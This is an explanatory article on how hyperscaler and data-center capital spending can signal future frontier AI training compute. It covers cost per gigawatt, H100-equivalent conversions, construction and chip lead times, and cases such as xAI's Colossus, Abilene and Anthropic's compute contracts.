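# Data-center spending as an early signal of frontier AI training compute

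## What is being tracked, and why should spending come before training compute?

Data-center spending is the money companies put into the buildings, chips and power equipment that AI systems run on. Companies report most of it as capital expenditure, or capex, which is what they spend in a given period on long-lived assets. Forecasters of AI progress watch this spending because training the largest AI models takes many thousands of chips working together for months, and companies have to order, house and power those chips before training can start. Spending plans may therefore show, a year or more ahead, how large the next models can be.

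### Training and its measure

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. A computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. The work consists of simple arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, called FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

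Developers train models on clusters, which are thousands of chips wired together to act as one machine. According to an August 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 27 megawatts of installed power, and used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At their peak speed in the number format Meta used, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, those chips could have done roughly 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so the run achieved about 40% of the theoretical maximum. Training compute thus depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are, how long they run and how well the software keeps them busy. Spending plans are mainly evidence of the number of chips.

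Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), have wanted more compute because, as Epoch AI wrote, larger scale has consistently brought better capabilities. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew about fourfold a year. Spending on training runs grew more slowly, at around 2.5 times a year, because better chips provided more compute per dollar. Better training methods also raise performance, so a forecast of compute is only part of a forecast of what models will be able to do.

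### Who pays and who uses

The biggest spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. The largest cloud and internet companies like these are called hyperscalers, and some counts add Oracle. Smaller companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, rent out AI chips. Google DeepMind trains on Google's own machines, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity. Oracle builds data centers for OpenAI and Meta, as International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* describes, and Amazon's very large site in New Carlisle serves Anthropic. The spending that will train a company's next model may therefore appear in another company's accounts.

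Hyperscalers used to pay for all this out of their own earnings, but that is changing quickly. The Decoder reported an Epoch AI analysis in which capex at the five largest was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, capex would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (November 2026) later found that only Microsoft had covered its latest quarter's spending from operating cash. Investors have covered the shortfall so far. Axios's *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported that the same five companies raised about $255 billion in debt and equity between January and early June 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

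Some of the borrowing does not appear on the hyperscalers' own books, so their reported capex misses part of the construction. According to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, a separate company, often a joint venture, usually raises the debt and owns the data center, while the hyperscaler holds a minority stake and signs a long lease. Meta did this with its $27 billion Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which it leases back from a joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl. *The economics of the AI boom*, one analyst's work on a personal research site, estimates that adding such deals would raise the 2026 total by roughly a fifth.

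### From announcement to model

Eight steps lie between a plan and a finished model, and something can go wrong at each.

1. A company announces a plan. Nothing obliges it to follow through, and even an honest announcement can mislead about dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that big sites open in stages which companies do not always spell out. Its forecast for Microsoft's Fairwater site had the first phase running in March 2026 and the whole site in September 2027, so a reader who credited the full capacity to the opening date would have been 18 months early.

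2. It signs contracts for chips, buildings or rented capacity. A contract can carry conditions or allow cancellation, and it is worth only as much as the buyer's ability to pay. That matters most when the buyer is a young developer whose obligations run far ahead of its revenue.

3. It secures land and power. Amazon bought a campus beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania with a contract for up to 960 megawatts, and two utilities then tried to hold it to 300. Size makes this step harder. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, says that some sites could readily take one gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor) but that five would "take some work".

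4. Builders put up the site. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ran from 1 to 3.6 years, with xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site at the short end. Delays reach the accounts as well. Microsoft's capex for the third quarter of 2026 came in below analysts' forecasts, and its finance chief put this down partly to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, as Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, relates.

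5. The chips arrive. In 2024 Epoch AI named two bottlenecks here: high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processor. A shortage of either can leave a finished building half empty.

6. Engineers turn the chips into a working cluster. They have to install, connect and test them, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the industry, notes a lag between the day a data center is operational and the day its chips are.

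7. The developer starts a training run. It may instead use the cluster for experiments, or for inference, which means running finished models to answer customers. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that a company might give as much as 80% of its capacity to training when a big run begins. A company with many paying customers may not be able to spare that much.

8. It releases the model. Runs fail, and a developer can also decide to keep a result to itself. Outsiders then see the spending and no model to go with it.

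This order is typical but can vary. Companies often buy land before announcing a project, and they order chips during construction. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About two-thirds of that, $30 billion, is for computing hardware, which arrives near the end. A company's capex forecast for next year, or a new building site, is therefore an earlier signal than the capex it has already reported.

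A developer needs chips before it can train on them, but a company can own many chips without using them for a large training run. Spending plans are therefore better evidence of how big a run could be than of how big it will be. A developer can also exceed the size its spending suggests by training for longer, temporarily diverting chips from customers, or linking several sites into one run. Epoch AI argues that linking sites is more practical than most people in the field believe.

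### What makes a good leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that tends to change before the thing being forecast. For example, permits for new houses are a leading indicator of finished homes, since builders need the permits first. An indicator can be useful without being perfect, but how useful it is depends on four things.

Signals of data-center spending differ in how early they appear. Epoch AI's database of data centers, for instance, includes planned sites only once construction has begun. Epoch AI says in its methodology that this mostly limits its view of the future to two or three years. Announcements can cover plans further ahead.

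An early signal can also be judged by how often it is right. It can mislead because a company may announce a site that never trains a frontier model, or because a developer may train a large model on capacity that nobody outside had noticed. Earlier signals tend to be less reliable. A press release comes years before a training run and may not lead to one, while a cluster that is already drawing power is strong evidence but gives little warning.

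The indicator also has to predict the size of training runs with some precision, because planners want to know how much the runs will grow. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030 would support training runs of 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Power varies fivefold across that range and compute thirtyfold, so even when the size of a site is known, much uncertainty remains about which chips will fill it and how long a developer will run them.

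Finally, spending figures can be distorted. Companies have reasons to talk up their plans, because large numbers attract investors and help in the queue for power. Financial accounts are harder to inflate but can still mislead. When Meta raised its 2026 forecast, it pointed to higher component prices, and a company that pays more for the same chips gets no more compute. Microsoft's capex fell short because of late deliveries, although its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Leasing through joint ventures also lowers reported spending without reducing the number of chips.

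### How cluster plans entered AI forecasting

The best-known early use of this reasoning is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and assumes that the largest training cluster grows about threefold (half an order of magnitude) every year. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the cluster's peak speed.

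| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 MW |
| 2024 | about 100,000 | billions | about 100 MW |
| 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW |
| 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW |
| 2030 | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 GW |

As evidence that this was already happening, Aschenbrenner cited Meta's purchase of 350,000 H100s, Amazon's nuclear-powered campus, a rumored 1 GW cluster in Kuwait and a reported $100 billion project by Microsoft and OpenAI for 2028. He had already drawn the trend, and these plans supported it unevenly. Two were rumors or press reports, and Meta's order was a company-wide total, not a single cluster. He also had a stake in the subject because he invests in AI, as Axios (2024) noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*.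 Still, the 2026 row looks sensible beside Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.4 million H100-equivalents for that year's largest site.

Two of Aschenbrenner's arguments have held up better than his individual examples. The first is that the relevant cost of training a frontier model is the cost of building the cluster. People often quoted about $100 million for training GPT-4, which is roughly the price of renting the chips for the length of the run. But nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months, he argued, and a developer also needs compute for experiments and failed runs. Forecasters therefore look at capital spending as well as the bill for a single run. His second argument is that power, land, permits and construction take longer to arrange than chips, which might take a year to get. If so, the earliest hints of a future cluster should come from power deals.

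He called the boom "investment-led", meaning that companies pay for clusters well before the clusters bring in revenue. But he expected the next round of investment to depend on returns from the last. Spending is therefore partly a response to earlier models, and a disappointing model could cut the next round short.

Epoch AI's August 2024 study was more cautious. It examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, given limits on power, chips, data and communication speed within clusters. That growth would lead to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Chips four times as efficient, a number format that halves the power needed and training for three times as long would together cut the power required by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or around 6 GW. Epoch AI compared this with reported plans for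 campuses of up to 5 GW and forecasts for the US grid, and concluded that such a run was probably feasible, with power the first limit reached. It also took the Microsoft and OpenAI project as a sign that large companies were preparing for that scale, but discussed only briefly whether they would pay for it and left the question open. An IFP analysis similarly judged US firms' plans to be in line with the clusters that continued growth would need by 2030.

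Forecasters in 2024 had to rely largely on press reports. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to check what companies are constructing.

At the end of October 2026, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the public capex forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft and got $720–740 billion for the year. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts this at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Most of it is going to AI, but the total also includes other capital projects and leaves out Oracle, the neoclouds and joint ventures such as Hyperion.

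## How much training compute does a dollar or a gigawatt buy?

Turning the hyperscalers' spending into training compute takes a chain of conversions. Part of the money goes to AI data centers. That part pays for some number of gigawatts, each gigawatt runs some number of chips, and the chips do arithmetic for as long as a developer keeps them on one training run. As a formula:

training compute = spending × share going to AI sites ÷ cost per gigawatt × H100e per gigawatt × FLOP per second per H100 × seconds of training × utilization × share of the fleet given to one run

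H100e is short for H100-equivalents. Someone who starts from a power figure instead of a budget can skip the first three factors.

### The factors

It is hard to tell from company accounts what share of capex goes to AI sites. Microsoft divides its capex into long-lived assets, such as buildings, and short-lived assets, mostly processors. But the short-lived group includes both GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and CPUs, which run most other software. In October 2026 Microsoft said it expected capex to accelerate in the first half of 2027, and it named CPUs first among the causes. CPUs add nothing to a count of H100e, so any estimate of the AI share is partly a guess.

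Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a May 2026 estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt up front, plus $0.9 billion a year to run the site. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of the up-front cost, and the building, land and utility works account for the other $12 billion. The estimate is for a typical US site that a hyperscaler owns, fills with Nvidia's GB200 servers and powers entirely from the grid. A company that builds its own power plant would probably pay more.

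Epoch AI has also published figures of $44 billion and $30 billion per gigawatt, which differ from the $38 billion figure mostly because they measure power at different points. The $44 billion is per gigawatt that the AI servers draw. The $38 billion is per gigawatt of IT power, which also includes the other computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets IT power 14% higher than server power, and 44 divided by 1.14 is 38.6. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20 to 40%, which brings the cost per gigawatt of the whole site down to about $30 billion. Multiplying a company's announced site power by $44 billion per gigawatt therefore overstates the cost by almost half.

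Estimates from the brokerage Bernstein, relayed in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, offer a rough outside check on Epoch AI's whole-site figure. They put memory makers' share at 3–4% of a site's cost, or $1–1.2 billion per gigawatt. That implies a total of about $30 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's figure.

The estimate of H100e per gigawatt relies on OpenAI, the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total power. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-center capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to about 1.7 million H100e, using the specifications of Nvidia's servers and assumptions about which generations OpenAI rented. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill was broadly similar. Dividing 1.7 million by 1.9 GW gives about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt. The 1.9 GW may well be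 whole-site power, in which case the matching price is $30 billion per gigawatt and each H100e costs about $33,000. At $38 billion per gigawatt, each costs about $42,000.

An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the format Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and about 2 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI defines H100e by the 8-bit speed and believes that most frontier training runs now use that format. The example below uses the 16-bit speed so its results can be compared with Llama's 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For an 8-bit run, the FLOP count would roughly double, but each operation would be less precise.

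The calculation also assumes 100 days of training at 35% utilization, compared with 72 days and 40% for Llama. Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum arithmetic that they complete. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. It differs from the share of its power capacity that a site draws on average, which Epoch AI puts at 71%.

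### One gigawatt, step by step

A one-gigawatt data center with 0.9 million H100e has a peak speed of 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it could do 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at peak speed, or 2.7 × 10²⁷ at 35% utilization. The lower figure is about 70 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

A developer is unlikely to give one training run all of its chips. A run that gets a quarter of the gigawatt would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one that gets the 80% Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 study would use about 2 × 10²⁷. The quarter is only an illustration, since how developers split their chips between training and other work has to be measured.

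Estimating compute from spending also requires the share that goes to AI sites and the cost per gigawatt. Suppose a company spends $100 billion and three-quarters of it goes to AI sites. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that $75 billion pays for about 2 GW, or 1.8 million H100e. All of those chips could do a training run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, and a quarter of them could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷.

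The one-gigawatt example works out at about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for every $1 billion spent on construction and chips. This up-front spending overstates the cost of a single run, because the site can do other work for years afterward. Epoch AI spreads the up-front cost over the life of the equipment, adds running costs and gets about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, 100 days would cost $2.3 billion. The yearly figure would be $13 billion if the servers lasted only three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

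### The exchange rate moves

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a gigawatt provides more compute each year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's Nebraska campus now has 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts (MW) of IT power, at a cost of $9.0 billion. For the third quarter of 2028 it projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW, at $15.0 billion. Cost and power would both rise by two-thirds, while compute would increase about 4.5-fold. H100e per gigawatt would rise from 0.84 million to 2.3 million, and the cost per H100e would fall from about $45,000 to $17,000.

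The change is sharper between individual buildings. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Omaha has 79 MW of IT power and costs $3.0 billion.

| Building | Starts operating | H100e added | H100e per GW | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 0.5 million | $75,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 0.6 million | $63,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 111,000 | 1.4 million | $27,000 |
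| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3.8 million | $10,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5.1 million | $7,500 |

On these numbers, $3.0 billion buys ten times as much compute in 2028 as it did in 2024. Much of that tenfold figure rests on assumptions, so it is not reliable enough to plan around.

 

Satellite images from May 2026 showed only cleared land at the sites of Buildings 4 and 5. The cost column varies only with H100e per gigawatt, because Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every chip and every year, reasoning that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. If the chips of 2028 cost more per watt than today's, a dollar will buy less compute than the table shows.

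Epoch AI has also revised its forecast for Omaha. Its table with observed entries through May 2026 had the site finishing in July 2027 with 320,000 H100e. Its newer page has the site finishing a year later with nearly three times as much compute. The delay probably explains part of the increase, because Epoch AI infers a building's chips from the date it opens. A delay can therefore reduce the compute available next year and still raise the eventual total.

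Broader measures give slower improvement than Omaha's 70% or so a year:

- Epoch AI says AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.
- OpenAI's fleet went from about 0.5 million H100e per gigawatt at the end of 2023 to 0.67 million a year later and 0.9 million at the end of 2025, a gain of about a third a year. A fleet improves more slowly than the newest building because the old chips stay in use.
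- Worldwide, newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025 while hyperscaler capex grew about 70%, which suggests that a dollar bought around 1.6 times as much as the year before. Some of this may come from companies moving their budgets toward AI, which would raise compute per dollar of total capex even if chips had not improved.

The choice between these rates makes little difference next year but a large difference later. Over three years, compute per dollar grows by a factor of 2.2 at 30% annual improvement and 4.9 at 70%.

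Here is the one-gigawatt example again with newer chips, still for 100 days at 35% utilization and 16-bit speed.

| Chips | H100e per GW | Whole gigawatt | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 0.9 million | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| All of Omaha, as projected for 2028 | 2.3 million | 6.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Omaha's projected fifth building | 5.1 million | 15 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

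The first row's inputs are uncertain. For a gigawatt already running in 2026, reasonable ranges are 0.6 to 1.4 million H100e (roughly the figures for Omaha's second and third buildings), 70 to 150 days, 30 to 40% utilization, and either number format. The whole gigawatt yields about 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP if every factor is at its low end and 1.4 × 10²⁸ if every factor is at its high end. The factors are unlikely to all be off in the same direction, and if they vary independently, the range narrows to about 2 to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. All of these totals depend on judgments about the input ranges.

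That uncertainty applies when the power is known, and estimating the power adds more. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The share of the fleet used for one training run adds a further spread of threefold or more.

### Spending that adds no compute

Capex can also rise because the same equipment costs more, and in 2026 the usual explanation is memory. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. These shares don't measure inflation, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* attributes the growth to chips carrying more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

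The 63% is also a share of component costs alone. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that these costs, about $53 billion in 2025 for the four chip designers it tracks, exclude servers, networking, cooling and buildings. They also exclude the chip designer's profit. A 10% rise in memory prices would therefore raise a chip's component cost by about 6%, and the cost of the whole site by much less, unless sellers used the shortage to raise their own prices.

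Company statements about prices are better evidence. Microsoft (2026) told investors in April that it expected to invest roughly $190 billion in the calendar year, about $25 billion of it because of higher component prices. Amy Hood, its finance chief, said she gave the price figure to help investors judge volumes. On the same day, Meta (2026) raised its forecast for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, citing component prices and, to a lesser extent, data centers for later years.

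Hood said the price effect leans toward short-lived assets, which were about two-thirds of Microsoft's capex. If the full $25 billion effect fell on those assets, they cost about a quarter more than they would have at the old prices. Applying the same increase to the $26 billion of servers and networking in Epoch AI's typical gigawatt raises the total from $38 billion to about $44 billion, so a dollar buys around 14% less compute. This assumes that AI servers rose in price as much as Microsoft's other equipment and that Epoch AI's estimate did not already include the increase. The loss equals about seven months of the usual 30% annual improvement in chips, so higher component prices have slowed the fall in the cost of compute but not reversed it.

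Microsoft's forecast then fell twice, for reasons largely unrelated to its demand for chips. In the summer it dropped to about $175 billion, which CFO Dive attributes to an accounting change that will move more of Microsoft's future data-center leases out of capex. The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI revenue surpasses US100 bln* adds that the company now spreads long leases over 25 years instead of 15, and that its spending plans did not change. In October, late deliveries from other companies lowered the forecast to about $170 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the accounting change alone would look like a loss of 0.4 GW, although Microsoft gave up no capacity.

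Developers that rent chips can face price rises even on chips that are already installed, because cloud companies can charge more when demand outruns supply. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, so a fixed budget bought 23% fewer hours. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 site, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. That is at most $50,000 a year per H100e, since the price also covers the Colossus 2 share. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its fleet averaged around 1 million H100e, or about $16,000 each. Owning an H100e costs about $9,500 a year, based on Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. A developer's compute bill is therefore a poor guide to its chip count unless we know roughly what price it pays. Adding that bill to the cloud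 company's capex would also count the same chips twice.

Companies pay for much of a data center's construction before any chips arrive, so a company that is starting many new sites will report a lot of capex and little new compute. The reverse happens when it fills buildings it has already paid for. The share of Microsoft's capex spent on long-lived assets fell from about a third in the first quarter of 2026 to about a quarter in the third. Microsoft may have been filling existing buildings, but higher memory prices and smaller leases would also lower that share.

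### Does one run need one site?

Dividing a fleet's compute by four, as in the example, ignores where the chips are, which matters because they have to communicate during training. In the most common method, each group of chips works on a different batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results before the next step begins. This takes very little time inside a building, but between distant sites the data has to travel over long fiber links, and chips may sit idle until it arrives. Developers can reduce the delay by buying more fiber or by having each site take several steps between exchanges, though the second approach may make training less effective.

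Google has already trained a leading model, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several data centers, according to its 2023 technical report. IFP expects the practice to spread, and judged that the biggest clusters of 2030, at around 5 GW, would probably span several data centers and perhaps several regions. This and Epoch AI's case for linking distant sites are both forecasts, and neither shows how much efficiency a developer loses by splitting training across sites at the scale of several gigawatts.

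After the main stage of training, developers often have a model attempt many tasks and adjust it according to how well it does. This work is easier to divide among sites, because each site can generate attempts and send back only the results, which requires much less communication. The larger this stage becomes, the less a developer needs all its chips in one place.

The limit would matter more for some developers than for others. At the end of 2025, the largest site that Epoch AI's data showed OpenAI using was Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, with about 370,000 H100e. That was a little over a fifth of OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI may have shared the site with Microsoft. Anthropic's compute was more concentrated, with about 470,000 H100e at New Carlisle out of a total that Epoch AI puts at 1 million or more. Under the assumptions above, a 100-day training run could have used about 1.1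 × 10²⁷ FLOP at Fairwater Atlanta alone, or about 1.4 × 10²⁷ at New Carlisle. OpenAI's whole fleet, linked without loss and doing nothing else, could have done about 5 × 10²⁷ in the same time.

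## How long does it take for spending to reach a trained model?

The conversions above show how much training compute a budget can buy, but not when the compute arrives. The longer the delay between spending and compute, the more warning a forecaster gets. Chips bought for a finished building may be running within weeks, so their purchase gives little warning. Breaking ground on a gigawatt campus gives more, because the company is preparing for models that nobody has designed yet.

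The total lag is shorter than the sum of its stages because companies overlap them. It depends on the slowest item required for training. Companies order chips during construction, and they can start training in a site's first building while crews are still working on the last one.

### Stage by stage

Power often takes the longest to secure. The largest US power plants, those of 100 to 1,000 MW, have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI estimates two to three years for plants that serve AI, a judgment based on the view that strong demand may remove some of the obstacles that slowed earlier projects. Companies can get around the wait by buying power from a plant that already runs, paying to reopen a closed one, as at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, or installing gas turbines on site.

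Epoch AI measures construction time from the first visible land clearing until the whole site can draw 1 GW. This gives the range of 1 to 3.6 years mentioned earlier, in which some end dates were still projections. Epoch AI (2025) concluded that build times "can be 2 years or less". The start and end dates are both approximate. Clouds can hide a site from satellites and permits come in at intervals, so the first recorded capacity above 1 GW may be 1.2 or 1.5 GW. Some companies also call a site operational when it first draws power, while others wait until a cluster comes online.

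Chip orders take less time. Meta waited six months for an expansion of 10,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, and analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for H100s. Epoch AI estimates about half a year. A company that orders early enough during construction avoids this delay.

Once the roof is on, crews still have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this by default, and more if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. That figure is an assumption, so Epoch AI's opening dates are not evidence of how long installation takes. Racks can go in much faster when the building is ready. OpenAI said it was running its first workloads at a campus in Abilene, Texas, about a month after the racks began to arrive.

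Training comes next, and the range used earlier for its length was 70 to 150 days. The time for testing and release varies even more. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, while xAI released Grok 3 about six weeks after its main training stage ended. Training and release therefore add roughly four to twelve months after a cluster is ready. Developers save some time by running experiments on older chips while they wait for new ones.

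### Two sites with dates

xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis is the fastest well-known case. xAI had first tried to work with Oracle's cloud business to train Grok 3, then bought its own chips because it expected to finish sooner that way.

| Date | Event | Months since work began |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | xAI starts work in Memphis | 0 |
| June 2024 | The Memphis chamber of commerce announces the project | 1 |
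| Early September 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI's founder, says 100,000 H100s are online, after 122 days | 4 |
| January 2025 | Musk says the main stage of Grok 3's training is complete | 8 |
| February 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3 | 9 |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 | 14 |

The June announcement gave forecasters eight months' warning of Grok 3. xAI was this fast largely because it skipped the two slowest stages. It moved into an empty factory instead of constructing a building, and it ran gas turbines on site while it waited for more grid power. Few companies will find an empty factory big enough for a gigawatt data center.

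xAI trained Grok 4 at its existing Colossus site after doubling the number of chips there. It used them mainly for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. A large cluster can thus produce several models over its life, and the lag from spending to trained model is shortest for the first.

Abilene is closer to the usual pattern. Crusoe, a data-center developer, started construction in mid-2024. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, their joint infrastructure program, in January 2025 and named Abilene as its first site. Oracle began delivering racks that June, and OpenAI was using them by July. First use came about 13 months after construction started but only six months after the announcement, so tracking construction would have given about twice as much warning.

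Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after construction began. If it kept to that plan, a training run on the whole campus could have started around mid-2026, and the resulting model would appear between late 2026 and mid-2027. OpenAI could train smaller models there much earlier, using only the first buildings. The lag at this site is therefore little more than a year for smaller models and up to three years for a run that uses all of it.

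### Why bigger projects take longer

The difference between Colossus and Abilene fits an argument that Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made in September 2025. They estimated how long a developer must wait for compute at different levels of investment.

| What holds the developer up | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
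| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The middle column shows how much the developer invests in compute, not the price of the item on the left. A developer that spends $30 million can rent a few hundred or a few thousand chips that a cloud company already has. At $3 billion, it needs a new building. At $300 billion, it may need more chips than the world's factories can make. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, produced one to two million H100s in 2024, and a $300 billion investment could require tens or hundreds of millions.

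A chipmaker upgrading an existing factory needs new machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML. These take 12 to 18 months to arrive and then have to be installed and tuned. A new factory also needs a site and permits. US chip factories took about 2.5 years to construct between 2010 and 2020, and federal environmental reviews averaged around 4.5 years for most of that decade, although Epoch AI expects reviews to be less of an obstacle now.

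Investment rises from $30 million in the renting row to $300 billion in the new-factory row, or four tenfold steps, while the lead time rises by four to five years. This gives the rule of about one extra year per tenfold increase. But the rule depends heavily on the last row. The three tenfold steps before it, up to the $30 billion factory upgrade, add only two years, or eight months each. In the same article, Epoch AI at one point uses eight months as its baseline and says that four months is plausible.

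Frontier developers are now entering the range that depends on that last row. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half of which fall due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Whether such a company waits four or five years for a new factory depends on how many factories chipmakers have already started, because a chipmaker that expects demand to grow can begin construction before any developer orders. TSMC's plant in Arizona, for example, takes about three years to build, but a customer that orders near the end of that period waits far less.

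Edelman and Ho also argue that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute. Nobody knows how much money a far larger model will earn, so investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding whether to pay for more than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. The longer each increase takes to build, the longer they must wait to decide on the next. Epoch AI extrapolates that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The argument concerns a developer's total compute. Epoch AI wrote that training runs could keep growing about fivefold a year for another year or two if developers moved more of their chips to training.

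Epoch AI itself raises several objections. Colossus shows that a determined company can build much faster than usual. At a very large site, crews can work on several buildings at once, and the owner gets some compute early because the buildings open one by one. Companies can also apply for permits before they have raised the money, which shortens the wait by months at little cost. Investors might not need to wait for a finished product if tests could show a model's economic value.

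These objections differ in strength. Colossus is the least relevant to the largest projects, since xAI saved time by avoiding construction. Phased opening matters more, but Epoch AI already allows for it by choosing lead times near the low end. It adds that owners may delay later buildings until the first ones have proved the design, which would mean building in sequence again. Getting permits early saves time only where permits are the slowest step. Meta's Hyperion campus is evidence against the objections, since Epoch AI puts its lead time at four to five years, with more than 1.5 GW expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI concedes that there is little evidence on how far extra spending can shorten lead times.

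### From contract to compute at Anthropic

The premise that investors wait for the results of one round before they pay for the next can be compared with Anthropic's finances. In 2026 the company filed an S-1, the prospectus US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) cites the filing as showing that compute spending fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue per dollar of compute spending therefore rose from $0.40 to $2.08.

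Between those two quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew 30-fold, while its compute bill grew only about sixfold, from roughly $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company links this rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic signs for compute based on forecast needs, then pays "as compute becomes available to us", so its bill in any quarter reflects plans made a year or more earlier. Better models and more efficient software also raised revenue per dollar, so the ratio alone does not establish the lag.

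The 12 to 18 months is still one of the few figures from a frontier developer, and it falls within Epoch AI's one to two years for a new data center. It covers only the time from buying compute to receiving it, so training and release take additional time. It also combines contracts with very different delivery dates. Some of the chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom came online in 2026, and more will follow from 2027. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft start in November 2026, AMD is due to deliver its first chips to Anthropic in 2027, and one group of agreements with Google and other suppliers covers 2028 to 2031.

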